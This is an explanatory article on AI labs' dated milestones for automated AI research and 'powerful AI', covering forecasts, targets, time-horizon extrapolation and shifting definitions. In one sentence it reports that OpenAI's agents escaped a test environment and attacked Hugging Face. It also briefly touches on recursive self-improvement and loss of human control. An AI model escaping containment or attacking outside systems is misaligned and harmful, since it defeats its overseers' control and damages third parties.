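# Dated milestones for AGI and automated research as a planning tool at AI labs

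## What a dated milestone is, and which dates the labs have given

A dated milestone is a named capability with a stated date, which an organisation uses to plan its work. The best-known examples in artificial intelligence (AI) come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 it gave dates of September 2026 for an "automated AI research intern" and March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher". Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Both companies spend heavily on systems that nobody has built yet, so they need to estimate when those systems will arrive.

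These dates build on an older idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Companies define AGI differently, which makes it hard to schedule. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred a narrower goal. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he said that OpenAI wanted a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". Anthropic uses its own term, "powerful AI", for systems at or above the level of Nobel laureates in most fields that can work alone for hours, days or weeks.

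### Agents, automated research and recursive self-improvement

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent repairing a failed experiment can read the error logs, change the code, rerun the experiment and check the result. Anthropic's definition adds that agents do this with limited supervision, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, which cites the prospectus for the company's share sale. The milestones differ largely in how limited that supervision is.

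Automated research means giving agents the work of developing AI, which involves much more than coding. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into six phases, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The phases are deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A failure in one phase can hold up all the others. Between January and August 2026, OpenAI's researchers gave agents more work of every kind, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents produced.

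OpenAI's two milestones are at different points on this path. The research intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, written for Fortune, Kahn (2026) describes the automated AI researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Of the six phases, the intern mostly handles building, running and analysing, while the researcher would also handle deciding.

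Agents in late 2026 were still uneven at this work. In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its own agents' success rate without help was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) begins when AI does enough of the research that each new system helps to build the next. OpenAI defines it broadly, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Kahn describes a stronger version, in which models design and build the next generation with little human intervention. Whether RSI has begun depends on which definition is used. CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, reported that AI did not yet have the capability. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic from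 the inside and found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (uncertainty range about 1.3 to 3 times). According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. The two accounts are compatible, because AI can speed up its own development a good deal while people still run the process.

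Outsiders watch these dates closely because automated research could make AI either safer or more dangerous. Some researchers hope it will produce breakthroughs in alignment, the work of making AI follow human intentions and values. Kahn writes that many safety experts fear other capabilities would advance faster than alignment and move beyond human control. OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and it denies that its reasons for automating research make rapid RSI a goal in itself. Automating research is hard to distinguish from pursuing RSI, however, because the automated researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028 is meant to advance deep learning, the technique underlying its models, through "iterative improvements".

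### Forecast, target and planning assumption

A forecast is a statement of when something is likely to happen, whoever does it. A target is a date by which an organisation aims to do something itself. A planning assumption is a date that people base decisions on, although nobody has promised to meet it. The same date can be any of these, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what it means when the date is missed.

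If a forecast proves wrong, the forecaster misread the world and should revise it. A missed target is a failure of execution or ambition, and the organisation can respond by spending more money, setting a later date or adopting an easier definition. A planning assumption should be judged by whether the decisions based on it were sensible given what people knew at the time. Suppose a lab forecasts that a dangerous capability will most likely arrive in 2029, but sees a one-in-five chance of it arriving by the end of 2027. The lab may still want its safeguards ready by the end of 2027, because preparing two years late could do far more damage than wasting some money by preparing two years early.

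OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, although the company's first wording was ambiguous. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying in the October 2025 livestream that both dates were "plausible", which sounds like a weak forecast. But in the same session he called the two objectives the "core thrust of our research program". The Information, in *How Realistic is OpenAI’s 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* (2025), called the dates a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, wrote that the company was "aiming to build" both systems. The March 2028 date counts as a target because Altman also used the word "goal", and because by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting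 its progress towards 2028 as progress on something it was making.

OpenAI also publishes ordinary forecasts, which predict progress without committing the company to deliver it. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, though it conceded that it could be wrong.

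Anthropic's date also began as a forecast, that powerful AI "will emerge", without naming who would build it. But the forecast opened a set of recommendations to the White House, where the date served as a planning assumption. Anthropic asked for an additional 50 gigawatts of dedicated power by 2027, secure channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and government testing of models for national security risks. An official who thought powerful AI was twenty years away would have little reason to hurry with most of these requests.

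The assumption was firmer than the belief behind it. Anthropic cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for its date. Amodei restated that essay's view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing that powerful AI could be one to two years away but could also be "considerably further out". He defended acting on so wide a range by saying that "we have to do the best we can to plan anyway". That is a fair defence of planning under uncertainty, but readers of the government submission alone could easily have mistaken the date for a confident prediction.

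Unlike a weather forecaster, Anthropic can also influence whether its forecast comes true. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argued that the basic development of AI seems inevitable and is driven by market forces, which makes it natural to speak in forecasts. Yet according to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals without it. Readers can therefore learn from the words "forecast" and "target" what a speaker has committed to, but little about how hard the speaker is working to make it happen.

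### The main dates

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Milestone and date | Stated by, and when | Type of statement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern, September 2026 | Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | Target | OpenAI declared it met in September 2026, by its own measurements |
| Automated AI researcher, March 2028 | Altman for OpenAI, October 2025 | Target | Not yet due; OpenAI claimed "strong progress" in September 2026 |
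| Powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025 | Forecast, used as a planning assumption | Window still open |
| More significant discoveries by AI, 2028 and beyond | OpenAI, November 2025 | Forecast | Not yet due |

More recently, in June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed regularities by which AI systems improve as developers add computing power. Counted from June, that gives mid-2027 to mid-2028, later than the window in Anthropic's government submission. He had also said one to two years in January, so the estimated time remaining had not shrunk in five months. It is hard to hold anyone to phrases of this kind because, unlike a fixed date such as "March 2028", the dates they imply move forward with the calendar.

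### Why a lab needs a date

The data centre, chips and electricity supply needed to train a model have to be ordered while the model is still an idea. The size of the order depends on what the lab expects to be training and selling when the capacity is ready.

Anthropic's contracts show roughly how far ahead this reaches. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, reports an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Another set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, runs into 2029 and costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, more than the $16.3 billion in revenue Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. The company could only sign because it expected rapid growth, and it can't easily back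 out if that growth doesn't come. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years and reported that most of them were noncancelable.

Even Anthropic's idea of powerful AI involves hardware. Amodei's full definition includes the ability to run millions of copies of a model on the resources used to train it, and he notes that this matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Under that definition, late construction of the clusters could delay the milestone too, however capable the model is.

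The published sums and terms don't prove that the date for powerful AI determined the contracts. A company that expected only strong demand for somewhat better versions of its current models might have ordered much the same capacity.

A large training run needs a similar lead time, since engineers must reserve the machines and prepare data and tests before it starts. So does hiring, because new researchers take time to find and then to become useful. But the public evidence that labs work backwards from a date here is thin, and some of it points to other causes. OpenAI reported that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and researchers who moved from other areas. The growth picked up after an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no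 milestone is known to have moved people as fast.

### Why a lab might publish one

A lab can plan internally without a public date, so one that announces a date has some further purpose, and the companies have named a few. OpenAI says it reports on automated research so that the public can debate where the technology is heading, and it wants all such companies to be legally required to track their progress towards RSI. Amodei worries that legislation is slow. He argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to powerful AI in the several years Congress can take to act. Anyone who believes this would see an early date as a warning.

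Raising money is another obvious possible motive, though the evidence for it is circumstantial. The Information reported that OpenAI announced its two research dates on the same day it presented its corporate restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East covered the dates alongside a $1.4 trillion plan for computing capacity, and investors asked to fund construction on that scale will want to know its purpose. A date may also help with recruiting, if ambitious researchers like to work where a breakthrough is expected, but that is a guess.

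In 2024 Amodei explained that Anthropic said little about the benefits of powerful AI partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". Forecast dates raise the same suspicion. When Anthropic told the government that powerful AI was near and asked for 50 gigawatts of new power, it may have been giving its honest view of the national interest. But it is also a very large buyer of computing capacity, which runs on electricity, so its commercial interest would have led to the same submission. To tell the two motives apart, an outsider would need internal records or a case in which the company's forecast conflicted with its commercial interest.

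## Choosing the date

OpenAI took its dates from its internal research plan and announced them publicly. Anthropic's date began as a passing remark in an essay by Dario Amodei and became firmer as the company repeated it. Neither company showed a calculation that led to a particular month, but both have pointed to growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which looks steady enough to extrapolate.

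### OpenAI's livestream

OpenAI (2025) announced its dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, began by measuring progress by how long the tasks a model can do would take a person. Researchers call this length a time horizon. He put the time horizon of the models of the time at about five hours, citing contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition in which they had matched the best human contestants. A full statement of a time horizon includes a success rate, usually 50%, but Pachocki didn't give one.

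He expected the horizon to keep growing quickly through better algorithms and more computing power. He put particular weight on test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on a problem rather than during training. He argued that it had room to grow by "orders and orders of magnitude", because models still used little of it on each problem and people would happily devote entire data centres to a scientific breakthrough.

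Pachocki said OpenAI planned for the progress it expected, and he described the dates as internal goals and as "how we plan and organize". The research intern was due in eleven months, which he called "quite close", and the automated AI researcher in twenty-nine months. He didn't explain how OpenAI derived either date from a five-hour horizon.

Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, a caveat that also appears in a viewer's notes, *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*. Altman called the dates plausible but said that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported his strongest warning, "We may totally fail at this goal", from a recap he posted on X. None of these caveats included a probability, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI saw a 30% chance of building the intern by September 2026, which would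 make the date a stretch goal, or an 80% chance, which would make it closer to a schedule.

The September 2026 date probably had better support than the March 2028 one. Answering a question about unreleased models, Altman said that OpenAI's researchers develop many separate pieces and can predict fairly well how they will work together. He said OpenAI already had many of these pieces, which gave it "a realistic shot" at a very important step forward by September 2026. OpenAI probably didn't also have most of the pieces for March 2028, so that date must have depended more on the trend continuing. Altman noted that March 2028 would be almost exactly five years after the launch of GPT-4, but he didn't give this as a reason for choosing it.

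When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Pachocki said that OpenAI had once imagined it as a single point with a before and an after, but now saw a gradual transition that people would later recognise as having happened over a number of years. Winning at chess, winning at Go, holding a conversation and solving mathematical problems had each looked like an obvious milestone on the way to AGI, and OpenAI had come to treat such achievements as rough signs of how many years remained. His answer helps to explain why OpenAI set a date for a particular system it means to build rather than for AGI, since a planner can't assign a month to a gradual transition.

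The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* described the result as OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research. The company's earlier public estimates were much looser. According to Lockwood, who collects AI predictions on a personal website, OpenAI said in May 2023 that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be achievable within ten years. More than two years later, Pachocki said in the livestream that it was possibly less than a decade away. The estimate had hardly changed in that time, so a phrase like this would be of little use to anyone scheduling research.

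### How Anthropic's date became firmer

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He said that timing deserved a separate essay and asked readers to assume that powerful AI would come reasonably soon, so that he could focus on the five to ten years after it arrived. According to Lockwood, Amodei gave a range of 2026 to 2027 in a January 2025 essay on export controls.

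Anthropic's submission to the White House followed on 6 March 2025. In the letter, Anthropic (2025) gave a careful estimate of the earliest likely arrival, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", based on "current research trajectories". It also predicted without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. An official who read the whole letter could have concluded that Anthropic was confident powerful AI would arrive by January 2029 and thought it possible by 2027.

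The firmer wording, that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", comes from Anthropic's web page summarising the letter. The summary turned "could" into "will", dropped "as soon as", and narrowed 2027 to its early months, so the earliest possible arrival became the expected one. Anthropic also credited the prediction to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had made no such claim. Nothing public shows whether the company meant to strengthen its forecast or summarised it badly.

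| Statement | Wording | Arrival it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| Anthropic, letter of March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 at the earliest |
| Anthropic, web summary of the letter | "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | A window of a few months |
| Amodei, January 2026 | As little as one to two years away, or considerably further | 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest |
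| Amodei, June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, on that condition |

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the fullest public account of his reasons. It starts from the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. He argued that AI's abilities had grown smoothly for a decade while public opinion swung between excitement and claims that progress had stopped. Three years earlier, AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and now some of the best engineers he knew had it do almost all their coding. He also cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. If the exponential growth continued, he wrote, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

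This argument supports "a few years" much better than it supports "one to two". A forecaster can infer from a smooth curve that AI will keep improving, but can't get a date from it without knowing where on the curve a Nobel laureate's ability lies, which Amodei didn't say. He was also more confident in the longer range, seeing a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. According to the summary of his 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he expected it in "just a few years".

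His June wording sounds more confident than January's "decent chance", but the June forecast depends on the scaling laws holding, and readers would need to know how likely he thought that was to compare the two.

### Working out a date from a trend

A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate can be turned into a date. The wait is

t = d × log2(H/h)

where h is the present horizon, H is the horizon the milestone needs, and d is the time the horizon takes to double. The term log2(H/h) is the number of doublings between the two horizons.

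METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Suppose that a research intern needs a horizon of 24 working hours, or three eight-hour days. That is 1,440 minutes, 6.7 times GPT-5's horizon, so the horizon has to double about 2.75 times. If each doubling takes 131 days, it reaches 24 hours 360 days after GPT-5's release, in August 2026. Suppose also that an automated researcher needs to handle a 500-hour project, about three months of full-time work. That takes 7.1 doublings, or 934 days, which gives a date of February 2028.

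| Doubling time | 24 working hours | 500-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | February 2027 | August 2029 |
| 131 days | August 2026 | February 2028 |
| 89 days | April 2026 | May 2027 |

The slowest of these rates is close to the older trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR measured the other two, a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

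At the middle rate, both results fall within a month of OpenAI's targets. This is only an illustration. OpenAI hasn't said that it used such a method, and METR published these figures three months after the livestream. The match also depends heavily on the choice of 24 and 500 hours. A 250-hour project would move the second date to October 2027, and a 1,000-hour project to July 2028.

The projected dates depend more on the doubling time than on the starting point, especially for distant milestones. Starting from Pachocki's five hours instead of METR's 214 minutes brings the dates at the middle rate forward by only about two months. Moving from the fastest to the slowest rate in the table delays the date for 24 hours by ten months and the date for 500 hours by twenty-seven. A lab that plans several years ahead therefore relies heavily on the doubling time, which researchers can only estimate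 from past models.

The estimated doubling time for task length depends on which models and years a forecaster picks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at roughly four months and gives three examples. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first year alone would have expected tasks of about 34 hours by the spring of 2026, almost three times what Opus 4.6 achieved.

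Anthropic wrote that, if the trend holds, tasks that take a skilled person days could come within reach during 2026, and tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027. The formula gives similar dates. If the horizon starts at 12 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches about 57 hours by that December and about 460 hours by the end of 2027.

Planning on such a result requires a wide margin, partly because a 50% success rate is a low bar. A system with a 500-hour horizon would fail at half of its three-month projects, and someone would have to identify the failures. A lab that wanted to rely on the work would need a higher success rate and would have to wait longer for it.

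A lab could also reach its milestone and be unable to confirm it with METR's test. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and both horizons in the table are longer than that. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

The trend also may not cover everything an automated researcher would have to do. The horizons Anthropic quotes are for software tasks, while a researcher must also decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying them out, and that this kind of judgement might not improve with more computing power and data. In that case, the horizon could keep doubling without producing an automated researcher.

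Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. The increase suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but the test favours the models because it uses only moments when the person had chosen badly. It also covers only the choice of a next step within a project, which is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

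The doubling time may not stay constant. Shortages of chips or electricity could lengthen it. Amodei expects it to shorten, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so helps the company build new models faster. If he is right, a calculation that assumes a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late.

### A month, a range or a probability

OpenAI's choice of a single month lets managers work backwards from it and outsiders check whether the company has delivered. But a month suggests more precision than the evidence supports. The date for a 500-hour project shifts by more than two years depending on which doubling time in the table one uses, so nobody could have picked March 2028 over March 2027 or March 2029 from the trend alone. The date makes more sense as a target than as a forecast, since a team needs a deadline even when several would be equally reasonable.

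Anthropic's letter used a range, but the words "as soon as" give only its early end. An early date is enough for deciding when safeguards should be ready, but it is much less useful for deciding how much computing capacity to order, because a buyer also needs to know how long it might be paying for machines before there is powerful AI to run on them.

A forecast is more informative when it gives a probability as well as a date. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that there was a 60% or greater chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). By this he meant a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He said he had come to this view reluctantly, from publicly available information. His date is nine months later than OpenAI's, but his milestone is harder, since OpenAI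 has described its automated researcher as working under human supervision.

Clark's estimate gives planners a reason to prepare for both outcomes, which OpenAI's "plausible" does not. At exactly 60%, there is still a two-in-five chance that the capability won't have arrived by 2029, and a company that would go bankrupt in that case should not bet on its arrival. But nobody can prove a single probability wrong. If people are still running AI research when 2029 comes, Clark can fairly reply that he allowed for it. It would take a long series of such forecasts to check whether the events he gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

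A lab can also leave predictions about dates to its leaders as individuals. Lockwood reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. As reported, this is a forecast about AI in general and sets no goal for Google DeepMind. The company can therefore change its plans without explaining a missed date, but outsiders have very little to hold it to. "Start to emerge" is also vague enough that people could argue in 2035 about whether it had happened.

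### What outside forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the labs disagree with one another at least as much as the labs do. At the fast end, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. With those figures and GPT-5 as the starting point, the formula gives a 500-hour horizon between December 2027 and April 2028, a range that includes OpenAI's target. AI Futures didn't make this calculation, which has all the weaknesses of the others, but the result shows that OpenAI's date doesn't require faster progress than some outsiders already estimate.

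The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), found that they expect AGI much later. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Lockwood reports that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, was also sceptical and thought AGI was more than ten years away.

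These forecasters have no data centres to fill, so they have less reason than the labs to favour early dates. Their dates may still be too late, since the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 also exists because the two dates answer different questions. The panel estimated when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. OpenAI's target concerns one occupation, in which people work on computers and can check many results by running code. An AI could do most of OpenAI's research in 2028 and still be a worse barrister or diplomat than a good human for many years afterwards.

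## Defining what counts as reaching the milestone

A lab that sets a date for a milestone without a fixed definition can meet the date by building a better system or by lowering the standard, and outsiders may be unable to tell which happened. The lab therefore has to define the milestone before the date arrives. OpenAI gave its clearest definition of its AI research intern in September 2026, in the same post that announced it had built one.

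### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI's leaders described the two systems differently on at least five occasions in eleven months.

| When | Research intern, due September 2026 | Automated AI researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Speeds up OpenAI's researchers, using a lot of computing power | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
| March 2026 | Takes on a few specific problems, with tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents tackle problems too large for people, who still set the goals |
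| April 2026 | Works from specific technical ideas | Works alone for longer, from less specific instructions |
| June 2026 | No new wording | AI does a "significant fraction" of research alongside OpenAI's staff |
| September 2026 | Does well-defined tasks under human direction, some of them a few days long | Works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment |

In the October livestream, Pachocki described the intern by its effect on the company, saying OpenAI wanted interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". Altman wrote in a post that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The 2028 system would be "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that it would handle entire research projects, and The Decoder called it fully autonomous.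 Pachocki's presentation did not specify how long a "larger" project would be or how much acceleration would count as meaningful.

The following spring, Heaven (2026) quoted him in the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* as wanting an intern that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days". This standard is easier to test than acceleration, since a lab can time people on the same tasks. It is also narrower, because Heaven described an intern that handles a small number of specific problems, and a system could do that without speeding up OpenAI's research very much.

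The plans for the 2028 system had become more ambitious. In October Pachocki had spoken mainly about automating OpenAI's own research. Now, according to Heaven, the system would tackle problems too large or complex for people to cope with, in mathematics, biology or even business and policy. But Pachocki now added that people would stay in charge and set the goals. The Decoder, reporting on the same interview, wrote that the AI of the time could do experiments over a weekend that had once taken Pachocki a week of coding, but that he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

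In April, an interviewer on Unsupervised Learning's *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026) asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know that it had an intern. He said the intern differs from the full researcher in how long the system works mostly alone and how specific its instructions have to be. A person might give an intern a particular idea for improving a model or for running an evaluation differently. He didn't expect a system in 2026 to be able to act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment", though he thought OpenAI might get there at some point. He didn't say whether the 2028 milestone required that ability.

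Longer tasks tend to be vaguer. Pachocki observed that even when a year-long problem has a perfectly clear test of success, it is unclear what to do on the first day. A lab that moves from tasks of a few days to projects of several months is therefore also asking for more judgement, and can't assume that the same kind of test will work.

He also explained why OpenAI's older measures were becoming less useful. The company had used mathematics to guide its work on reasoning because problems can be extremely hard while their solutions are easy to check. By April, OpenAI was paying more attention to whether its models were useful in real research, which is closer to its goal but much harder to score.

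In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) changed the standard to a share of the work. They wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with" its own researchers. They no longer required any system to carry a large project from start to finish. They also called this an "internal belief", which suggests a forecast, although the same passage lists building an automated researcher among OpenAI's three main goals.

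Whether AI does a "significant fraction" of research depends on how the fraction is measured. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, or about three-quarters of all hours worked. Measured by hours, OpenAI had reached a significant fraction nineteen months early. But people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, so the agents' share would have been much smaller if measured by important decisions.

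The September definition of the intern kept the requirement for tasks lasting a few days and specified that humans would direct the work. It dropped the earlier references to research acceleration and GPUs. OpenAI said elsewhere in the post that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but no longer made this a requirement for the intern. OpenAI named the subjects the automated researcher would work on and said it would work "under human supervision", but did not give a task length, a success rate or a share of the work.

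### Whether a "true" automated researcher can have a supervisor

In October 2025, Altman promised a "true automated AI researcher", and the September 2026 version works under supervision. The same system could fit either description, depending on how much people supervise it.

Suppose a system receives a goal, works alone for three months and hands in a result, which a senior researcher then reviews. Most human researchers work under this kind of supervision. The system also delivers a large project autonomously, so it fits the descriptions of both a supervised researcher and an autonomous one.

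Suppose OpenAI runs thousands of agents on two-day tasks, while people choose the tasks, check the results and fit them together. The agents, working under supervision, might do most of the company's research, but none would deliver a larger project autonomously. This arrangement, which amounts to a large number of research interns, would meet the June and September wordings but not October's. Engadget's description of the 2028 system as "even better" than the intern would fit it well enough.

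The September wording is therefore weaker. A system that could run a large project alone could presumably also work under supervision, but many supervised systems couldn't run such a project. Kahn's reading, in which the system sets its own research questions, goes further than anything OpenAI claimed in September. It can still fit with Pachocki's remark about people setting goals, if a person asks for a more reliable model and the system decides which questions to investigate.

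It's less clear that OpenAI meant to lower its standard. In March, when OpenAI was still calling the system fully automated, Pachocki was already saying that people would remain in charge, so "fully" may never have ruled out supervision. There is also a safety reason to insist on supervision. Kahn quotes Pachocki as writing in September that the core challenge was automating research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". A company could adopt that principle and still expect a very capable system. But the current wording doesn't make clear whether people will supervise the automated researcher as a precaution or because it can't work without them.

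### What Anthropic means by powerful AI

Anthropic listed four properties of powerful AI in its letter to the White House in March 2025:

- Its intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, which includes handling text, audio and video, controlling a mouse and keyboard, and browsing the internet.
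- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a very capable employee would.
- It can act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic summed up the result as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Its milestone is much broader than OpenAI's, which concerns one kind of work. Testers could check a system's use of interfaces fairly directly, but comparing it with Nobel laureates is harder, because the prize recognises a discovery that may have taken decades and laureates don't have to pass an exam. There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering, three of the four fields that Anthropic named.

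The letter's list also omits the millions of simultaneous copies in Amodei's own definition. A model that matched laureates but cost too much to run more than a few copies at once would have all four properties and still not meet that definition.

### Greenblatt's test of the 2027 forecast

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to work out what would prove Anthropic's forecast wrong. He chose automation as the test and argued that powerful AI should, at a minimum, be able to do all or virtually all AI research and development, with people perhaps settling an occasional conflict between priorities. He thought employees of AI companies could judge this fairly easily, but that automation of other sciences would take longer to confirm, because an AI might have the ability well before anyone had given it the knowledge for a particular job.

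Greenblatt allowed "early 2027" to run to the end of June, and would count the forecast as wrong if AI was obviously incapable of this kind of automation by then. He took Anthropic to mean a probability of about 50%, since its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could". He also found the phrase "hours, days, or even weeks" ambiguous, since it might refer to how long the AI runs or to how long a person would need for the same task. If an AI works faster than people, it could do several months of human work in a week.

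Planners can't wait until July 2027 to learn whether the forecast was right, so Greenblatt looked for earlier signs. He started from AI 2027, a published scenario of very fast progress in which a comparable system arrives in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. To produce powerful AI by March 2027, developers would have to make the scenario's remaining 27 months of progress in 17 months, roughly 60% of the scenario's time.

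If the scenario is shortened in this way, AI outperforms the best human coders in mid-November 2026 and fully automates research engineering at AI companies by the end of that year. On this schedule, AI should already have been making research engineers about three times as fast by June 2026, and usually completing tasks of several weeks. Figures OpenAI published in September suggest that its agents were well short of this. Over the previous six months, more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once.

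Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because of METR's trend. He expected that trend to give a time horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, but only three hours at 80%. He halved METR's horizons to estimate performance inside AI companies, where he expected the work to be messier than the test tasks.

He also thought that much work would remain after AI reached a long horizon. To automate engineering completely, AI has to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and the last few missing skills may be especially hard to train. Powerful AI might then take another one to four years. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

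Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. METR's reading of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview came well before December. METR also found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which, though uncertain, was a bigger gain than he expected from a tenfold increase in engineering speed. These findings weaken his argument from the trend, but they have less bearing on his claim that AI could automate engineering and still be some way from powerful AI.

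Some readers told Greenblatt at the time that his trend was too slow. One argued that horizons were doubling every three and a half months, citing the gold-medal results of OpenAI's and Google's models at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt replied that he expected about five and a half months, perhaps somewhat less, and that Anthropic's forecast would need doublings in under a month. In 2026, METR, Anthropic and AI Futures published estimates of about three to four and a half months, which support the reader's figure more than Greenblatt's but are still much slower than the rate he said the forecast required.

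Another reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a pattern will continue from how long it has lasted. If a trend has held for n years, the chance that it holds for one more is

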